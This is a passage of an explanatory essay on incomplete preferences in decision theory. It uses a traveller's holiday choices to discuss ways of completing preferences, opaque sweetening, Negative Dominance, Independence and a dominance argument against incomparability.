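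Nishimura and Ok also consider a person who asks for advice whenever she has no preference of her own. Suppose the traveller asks a friend who ranks Amsterdam first, then Beijing, Cairo+ and Cairo. If she always follows the advice, her choices match the friend's ranking, but her only confident preference is still for Cairo+ over Cairo. Combining confident preferences with advice in this way always meets both conditions, as long as the adviser never ranks a trip below one that the traveller considers worse or equally good.

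An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell that she is following advice. Nishimura and Ok show how to use choices that fit their theory to work out the preference structure with the fewest gaps. For this traveller, that structure has no gaps and includes her friend's opinions as if they were her own.

### Looking for the nearest ranking

A modeller who needs a single ranking could look for the one closest to the traveller's preferences. That requires a measure of distance, and the obvious measure does not identify a closest ranking.

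niplav, who represents preferences as arrows between options, proposes repairing them with the fewest possible changes, where adding or removing an arrow counts as one change. The repaired preferences must form a strict ranking, so niplav treats gaps as a defect along with cycles. The traveller without a voucher has no arrows among the three cities. Each of the six rankings needs three new arrows, so all six are equally close. With the voucher there is one arrow, from Cairo+ to Cairo, and each of the 12 strict completions needs five more.

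Nishimura and Ok report the same difficulty with Kemeny, Snell and Bogart's standard distance between rankings, which also counts disagreements about pairs. Every strict completion is equally close to the original preferences, because it adds one preference for each gap. Filling a gap with a tie does not help, because indifference takes two arrows, one in each direction, and so counts as a bigger change than a strict preference.

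Counting changes works better for cycles, but not perfectly. If the traveller prefers Cairo to Beijing, Beijing to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cairo, reversing any one of these preferences gives a ranking, so three rankings are equally close. Each is two changes away, because a reversal removes one preference and adds another. By this measure, the traveller with cyclic preferences is closer to a full ranking than the traveller with gaps, who needs three changes. That seems wrong if the aim is to respect what people prefer, since only the first traveller has to give up a preference.

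The draft *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* raises the question of whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one. A commenter suggested counting each removal as 1.5 changes, but repairing the cycle would still be the smaller change, at 2.5 against 3 for filling the gaps. The commenter also suggested letting people's preferences about their own preferences influence the repair. That could sometimes decide between repairs, for instance if the traveller wanted to become someone who prefers short flights, but she may have gaps in those preferences too.

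The draft calls the number of equally close rankings the "confusion" of a set of preferences. In niplav's calculations, the average confusion rises with the number of options, and niplav conjectures that it rises without limit. When several rankings are equally close, niplav notes, it is unclear which options someone who acts on them should aim for. Some features of the preferences survive every repair. For example, if the traveller prefers each of the three cities to each of four weeks at home, every repaired ranking keeps the cities above the weeks at home, though the order within each group may vary.

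Finding the closest rankings can also take impractically long when there are many options, so niplav considers a faster method, HodgeRank. It gives each option a number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers match the arrows as closely as possible. With no arrows, every city gets 0. With a cycle of three equal arrows, the cities also get equal numbers, because each city has one arrow pointing to it and one pointing away. HodgeRank therefore produces the same three-way tie for a traveller with these three preferences as for a traveller with none.

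Nishimura and Ok instead measure distance by choices. For each menu (a set of options the agent might offer), they list the options a person could choose without preferring another on the menu. They make one list from her actual preferences and one from a proposed full ranking, then count the options that appear on only one list. The distance is the sum of these counts over all menus, and a best complete approximation is a full ranking with the smallest distance.

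For the three cities without a voucher, the best approximation is complete indifference. Its distance is zero, because the traveller and an indifferent person may both choose anything from any menu. Nishimura and Ok suggest measuring how indecisive someone is by the distance to the best approximation, which would make the traveller perfectly decisive even though she has no preferences at all. The measure cannot detect her gaps because, as Mandler observed about one-shot choices, indifference and incomparability allow the same behaviour.

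Nishimura and Ok prove that a best approximation is always a completion, and give a rule for finding it. In each completion, an option scores 2 to the power of the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The completion with the highest total is best. For the traveller, that completion ties Cairo+, Beijing and Amsterdam for first place and puts plain Cairo last. The three tied options are each at least as good as all four, and plain Cairo only as good as itself, so the total is 3 × 16 + 2 = 50. The next best completions score 40, for example the one that puts Cairo+ first and ties the other three.

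The best approximation has a distance of 3, compared with 13 for each of the 12 strict completions. Its only errors are on menus that include plain Cairo without Cairo+, together with Beijing, Amsterdam or both. On these menus it excludes Cairo, although she might well choose it. The approximation therefore adds a preference for Beijing over Cairo that she does not have. Before the voucher, it treated the two as tied. Neither trip has changed, but the approximation now ranks plain Cairo lower because a better version exists, even when the agent does not offer that version.

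There can also be several best approximations. Suppose the traveller prefers a good Cairo package to each of two others, one with a worse hotel and one with a worse flight, and has no other preferences among these three packages and Amsterdam. One best approximation ties Amsterdam with the good package, above the two worse ones. Another ranks the good package above everything else and ties Amsterdam with the two worse ones. Both score 40. So even a measure designed to predict choices does not always determine where Amsterdam should rank.

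### When a completion is harmless

The traveller can safely use a completion to make choices. If she picks one of the 12 rankings and always takes the highest-ranked option available, she never takes an option when she prefers another available one, because the ranking puts the preferred option higher. Her choices also never form a cycle. For example, choosing alphabetically follows one of the 12 rankings, and she can do it without believing that Amsterdam makes a better holiday.

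A conclusion drawn from one completion is safe if every other completion supports it too. All of them rank Cairo+ above Cairo, so the agent can predict that she won't take the ordinary Cairo trip when he also offers the trip with the voucher at no extra cost. A modeller who uses only one completion can check a result by asking whether any other completion would change it.

In some models, the gaps are in the data and not in the person's preferences. Nishimura and Ok mention voters who may have full rankings of the candidates but have revealed only part of them. A completion is then a guess at the voter's actual ranking, and further questions could show whether it is right. If a voter has no opinion on two of the candidates, further questions may instead lead her to form one.

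A completion is most dangerous when someone uses it to judge whether a person is better off. Suppose the travel company has overbooked Cairo and moves the traveller to Beijing. If its model ranks Beijing above Cairo, the company will conclude it has done her a favour. If its model ranks Cairo above Beijing, the company will conclude it owes her something. A model that ties them would imply that Beijing with even a one-cent voucher is better for her than Cairo. All three models are completions of her preferences, but she has made none of these judgements.

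Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, accept that completeness may be a justified simplification when researchers deliberately restrict what they study, for instance to choices rather than judgements. They are more doubtful about assuming completeness in systems that recommend products, because it could lead to recommendations the user would not want.

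In one example, Tversky and colleagues asked people about two programmes to clean up a polluted beach. The first cleans it completely for $750,000 a year, and the second cleans it partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make two programmes equally good, and the researchers inferred from it which of the original programmes each person preferred. By this method, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

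Cailloux and Destercke take such results as evidence of gaps, because their definition requires a preference to stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the way someone asks about it. If a preference is a judgement, the results are less decisive, because they could also come from unstable trade-offs, with pollution counting for more when people choose than when they fill in a figure. Either way, using one of these methods rather than the other to complete people's preferences will give a very different estimate of how many want the whole beach cleaned.

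## Sealed tickets: incomparable options under risk

So far the traveller has always known which trip she would get. Now suppose her travel agent has a ticket to Cairo and a ticket to Beijing, and tosses a coin to decide which goes in the left envelope and which in the right. He adds a €20 voucher to the left envelope, seals both and lets her take one. She knows where the voucher is but not how the coin landed. "Cairo+" and "Beijing+" are the trips with the voucher. As before, €20 is too little to settle her choice between the two cities.

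| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Cairo+ | Beijing+ |
| Right envelope | Beijing | Cairo |

Each envelope gives her an even chance of either city, and only the left one has a voucher, so it seems obvious that she should take it. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between Cairo+ and Beijing, and if it landed tails, between Beijing+ and Cairo. She has no preference in either case. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced this puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. She may certainly take the left envelope. The dispute is whether she may also take the right one, and Hare offers one extension of standard decision theory for each answer.

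### The case for taking the left envelope

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out Hare's arguments that she must take the left envelope. One is that the voucher gives her a reason to take the left envelope, and she knows of no reason to take the right one. Hare also compares her choice with a simpler one. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide which of the two tickets to put in a single envelope, then offers it to her with or without the voucher. She should obviously take the voucher. In both cases, she is choosing between an even chance of Cairo+ or Beijing+ and an even chance of Cairo or Beijing. If only the trips and their chances matter, she must therefore take the left envelope in the original choice too.

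Hare built a theory called prospectism on this idea. It permits a choice if and only if the choice has the highest expected utility on some completion of her preferences. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances.) The two utility functions introduced earlier for her preferences can illustrate this, if the voucher adds 0.1 to Beijing as well as to Cairo:

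| | Cairo+ | Cairo | Beijing+ | Beijing | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3.1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Second function | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The functions rank the cities differently, but the left envelope scores 0.1 higher on both. It would score higher on any completion, because every completion ranks Cairo+ above Cairo and Beijing+ above Beijing.

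The traveller can reach the same verdict without utilities. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The envelopes give her the same chances of a trip at least as good as Cairo and of one at least as good as Beijing, but only the left one gives her a chance of a trip as good as Cairo+. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, credit this argument to Ralf Bader. They also count Rabinowicz among those who reject the argument that she may take either envelope. This may be because, on his account of "better", the left envelope is better if every permissible ranking puts it above the right one, even if those rankings disagree about the cities.

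*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents another of Hare's arguments, which shows what the other side has to deny. If the agent added a voucher to the right envelope too, she would improve it however the coin had landed. It would then give her an even chance of Cairo+ or Beijing+, as the left envelope does. The only difference would be which side of the coin brings which city, which she does not care about. So she should be indifferent between the left envelope and the right one with a voucher, and prefer both to the right one without one.

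### The case for taking either

If the traveller could open both envelopes, she would have no preference between them. She already knows this, so it seems that she could have no preference now. Hare's theory of deferentialism allows this. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, gives the example of a rescuer who would have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. If she cannot tell which person is where, deferentialism still allows her to have no preference.

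Bales and colleagues defend a simpler principle called Competitiveness. It permits an action if, whatever happens, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. The right envelope passes this test. But when there is only one envelope, the traveller is worse off without the voucher whichever ticket is inside, so she must take it. Bales and colleagues therefore deny that the two choices are alike, even though the chances are the same.

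Bales and colleagues also point out that under prospectism, the agent is required to take the left envelope only if the chances are nearly even. With the two utility functions above, the requirement holds only if the chance that the left envelope contains the Cairo ticket is between 45% and 55%. Suppose she rolls a die and puts the Cairo ticket in the left envelope only on a six. Prospectism then lets her take either envelope, whereas in the version with a single envelope she should take the voucher whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch surprising, but it arises because, with the die, the left envelope probably holds the Beijing ticket and the right one the Cairo ticket, so the envelopes differ in much more than a voucher.

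Their reply to the argument about reasons is more successful. A man has lost all his clothes in a fire, and a charity offers him one of two boxes whose contents depend on a coin toss. On heads, the right box holds a voucher for a suit shop, a suit and a dollar, and the left box holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop and a suit. On tails, the right box holds the casual voucher and a dollar, and the left box holds the suit voucher. He wants a suit together with the casual voucher far more than anything else, so he should take the left box, the only one that might hold both. Counting each item as a separate reason would lead him to the right box instead, because both boxes give him the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right one has a dollar. The example does not affect the argument about chances, because the boxes offer different combinations of items.

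According to Lederman, Miriam Schoenfield accuses people who insist on the left envelope of an "expected-value fetish", because they require a choice that is certain to bring no improvement. Bader answers that stochastic dominance requires the same choice without using expected value.

Lederman also has an objection to the principle behind Competitiveness. His example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble matters as much to her as the last, each extra matchstick does too, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. But she has no preference about giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. She can choose between two bets on the same coin:

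| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick bet | Loses 4 matchsticks | Gains 4 matchsticks | Nothing |
| Marble bet | Loses 2 marbles | Gains 4 marbles | Gains 1 marble |

The matchstick bet is worth nothing to her and the marble bet is worth one marble, so she should prefer the marble bet. But whichever way the coin lands, she does not prefer the marble bet's result. On heads, it leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick bet would, and on tails with four fewer matchsticks and four more marbles. Competitiveness therefore allows her to take the matchstick bet. Deferentialism even allows her to refuse a coin toss between gaining 100 matchsticks and losing one.

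The case for the left envelope is therefore stronger. If the traveller takes the right one, she will find nothing to regret when she opens both, but she has to choose before then, knowing only the chances. The puzzle still has no fully satisfying solution. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody argues that no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints all at once.

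### A lottery she prefers, with no outcome she prefers

The left envelope may contain Cairo+, which is better than one of the tickets the right envelope may contain, but those two tickets never come up on the same toss. Lederman found a conflict that arises even without such a pair. Suppose the agent offers the traveller a choice between Beijing and a coin toss that sends her to Cairo+ on heads and Amsterdam on tails. Suppose also that the two utility functions describe her preferences over lotteries, so she prefers one lottery to another if its average utility is higher on both functions.

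| | Cairo+ | Amsterdam | Even chance of either | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3.1 | 1 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Second function | 1.1 | 3 | 2.05 | 2 |

The coin toss scores 2.05 on both functions and Beijing scores 2, so she prefers the toss. But she prefers neither Cairo+ nor Amsterdam to Beijing.

Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance forbids this. Under the principle, a person should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. (A certain trip counts as a lottery with one outcome.) Lederman (2023) defends it in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* by pointing out that a consumer takes home only one of a lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself. The principle does not apply to people who enjoy coin tosses or want to avoid making a decision. It is uncontroversial when preferences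 are complete, because it then only rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

Changing Beijing's scores would not remove the problem. If Beijing scored 2.9 on both functions, the traveller would prefer it to the coin toss but not to Cairo+ or Amsterdam, which also violates Negative Dominance. If it scored 2.5 on the first function and 1.5 on the second, she would have no preference between Beijing and the coin toss. But a 75% chance of Cairo+ and a 25% chance of Amsterdam would score 2.575 and 1.575, which beats Beijing on both functions. As long as Beijing scores between the other two trips on both functions, some odds produce a violation, unless Beijing's two scores match those of a lottery between them.

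Using more functions can remove the conflict. Suppose the traveller had one function for each of the 12 strict completions of her preferences. Some would rank Beijing first and others last, so she would have no preference between Beijing and any lottery over Cairo+ and Amsterdam. A gap in her preferences therefore does not by itself cause the conflict.

### Independence

Any set of utility functions that values lotteries at their averages satisfies a principle called Independence. Under this principle, A is at least as good as B for a person if and only if a lottery between A and C is at least as good for them as the same lottery with B in place of A. This applies to any third option C and any chance of A above zero. For example, if the traveller prefers Cairo+ to Cairo, she should prefer an even chance of Cairo+ or Beijing to an even chance of Cairo or Beijing.

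Without using utility functions, Lederman proves that Independence can conflict with Negative Dominance. He only has to add the assumption that Mira values a bet at its average when the bet involves only marbles or only matchsticks, or when the number of one of them is the same in every outcome. In the proof, (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to Mira, and so is a coin toss between gaining and losing four marbles.
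2. By Independence, a four-sided die with the results (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also worth nothing to her.
3. Now improve two of the results, from (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and from (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers this improved die to keeping what she has.
4. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), bring four marbles, so an even chance of them is worth their average, (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), bring four matchsticks, so an even chance of them is worth (4, −2).
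5. By Independence, the improved die is worth as much to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). So she prefers this even chance to keeping what she has.

She prefers neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) to keeping what she has, so Negative Dominance forbids the preference in step 5.

If a defender of gaps gives up Negative Dominance, Mira has to prefer a gamble for some reason other than her preferences among its outcomes. Giving it up also has an odd consequence for the traveller, who is permitted to take Beijing when the agent offers her Cairo+, Beijing and Amsterdam, but not when he offers her Beijing or a coin toss between the other two. A rule inspired by the philosopher Isaac Levi would remove the oddity by permitting only options that come first on some weighted average of her functions, which Beijing never does with the original numbers. But Lederman finds it implausible that the rule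 would permit Beijing when she is offered it with just one of the other trips, and not when she is offered all three.

Someone who thinks that gaps come from vagueness has a better answer. If the two functions are two acceptable ways of making "better holiday" precise, Cairo+ is better than Beijing on one and Amsterdam is better than Beijing on the other. So the coin toss definitely has an outcome better than Beijing, though it is indeterminate which. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if every acceptable way of making "better" precise ranks some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second. The coin toss meets this condition. But people who, like Raz, think that neither option is better and that vagueness has nothing to do with it can't use this explanation.

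A defender of gaps could give up Independence instead. Lederman describes a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and values a lottery at its average only if all its possible outcomes are comparable with one another. A coin toss between gaining four of each item and losing two of each has an average gain of one of each, and so does the coin toss in step 5. In this theory, Mira accepts the first toss but need not prefer the toss in step 5 to what she has. The theory requires step 2 or step 5 of the proof to fail, and Lederman knows of no good explanation of why either would. People usually reject Independence to allow for risk aversion, but Mira is not risk-averse.

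The remaining option is to deny that Mira values even simple bets at their averages. In his more formal paper, Lederman proves that Independence, Negative Dominance and gaps are then compatible. But the conflict returns if each simple bet is worth some definite number of marbles or matchsticks to her and she would exchange any such number for a suitable bet. Supposing only that she dislikes risk or wants each extra marble less than the last is therefore not enough to avoid it. Lederman's proof uses preferences with far more gaps. With these preferences, Mira would have no preference between keeping what she has and a coin toss between gaining 100 matchsticks and losing one.

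### A dominance argument against gaps

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue that no two lives are incomparable in how good they are for a person. Instead of Independence, they use a principle they call Personal Good, which says roughly that one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people better chances and everyone else equally good chances. "Better chances" here means stochastic dominance, as with the left envelope.

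Their example involves two people who might live as artists or as bankers, but holidays work just as well. Suppose Ann and Ben have each won a trip, and Cairo and Beijing are incomparable for both of them, with or without a voucher. The travel company can use either of two schemes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trips | Ann to Cairo, Ben to Beijing | Ann to Beijing, Ben to Cairo |
| Same trip | Both to Cairo+ | Both to Beijing |

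The argument runs as follows:

1. Each scheme gives Ann and Ben an even chance of either city, but only the same-trip scheme adds a voucher to Cairo. It gives both of them better chances, so by Personal Good it is better overall.
2. Sending both to Cairo is incomparable with sending one to each city, because only one person's trip differs and the two trips are incomparable for that person. The same is true of sending both to Beijing.
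3. Adding two small vouchers to Cairo does not change this.
4. So no outcome of the same-trip scheme is better than any outcome of the separate-trips scheme. By Negative Dominance, the same-trip scheme is not better overall, which contradicts step 1.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument by replacing Ann and Ben with groups of people. The argument then also applies to someone who can rank any two individual lives but thinks, for example, that more equality is sometimes incomparable with more total well-being.

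One could dispute step 3 by claiming that sending both to Cairo+ is better than sending Ann to Cairo and Ben to Beijing, since Ann is better off and Ben is not worse off. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this reasoning leads to cycles. For example, it makes each of these arrangements better than the next, and the last better than the first:

- Ann to Cairo+, Ben to Beijing
- Ann to Cairo, Ben to Cairo+
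- Ann to Beijing+, Ben to Cairo
- Ann to Beijing, Ben to Beijing+

A defender of gaps might instead reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because it can favour a lottery in which one person wins and the other loses over one in which they win or lose together. But the same-trip scheme treats Ann and Ben equally however the coin lands, so a concern for equality is no reason to deny that it is better. A more relevant objection is that people benefit from how their lives go, not from how they might have gone. Bader told Tarsney and colleagues that he would give up Personal Good. Tarsney and colleagues think its critics have good reasons to doubt it, but none obviously connected with incomparability.

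They consider it more natural for a defender of gaps to reject Negative Dominance. But people who think the traveller may take either envelope because neither has the better contents rely on a principle that implies Negative Dominance, so they cannot consistently reject it. Schoenfield, and Bales and colleagues, would therefore have to reject Personal Good or give up gaps.

The argument is weaker than it looks because Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict even if there are no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues describe a case with groups of one, two, four, eight and so on. In a simplified version, a lottery creates the groups one at a time, with a one in three chance of stopping after each. When it stops, the latest group has bad lives and all earlier groups have good ones. Each person who exists has a two in three chance of a good life, but the latest group always outnumbers the others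 combined, so there are always more bad lives than good. A second lottery swaps the good and bad lives. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. But for anyone who measures an outcome by total well-being, every outcome of the first is worse than every outcome of the second, so Negative Dominance implies that the first is not better. At least one of the principles must then have exceptions.

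The argument about Ann and Ben also does not carry over directly to one traveller who cannot weigh sights against food. Personal Good is plausible because people have interests, and Lederman notes that dimensions of value do not. He thinks the conflict between Independence and Negative Dominance should make us only slightly more confident that rational preferences are complete. If the traveller knows that neither Cairo nor Beijing is better for her, it is unclear what reason anyone could give her to form a preference. Unlike a money pump, the conflict does not threaten her with a loss either. If she turns down the coin toss and goes to Beijing, she gets a trip that she does not consider worse than either trip she might have had.
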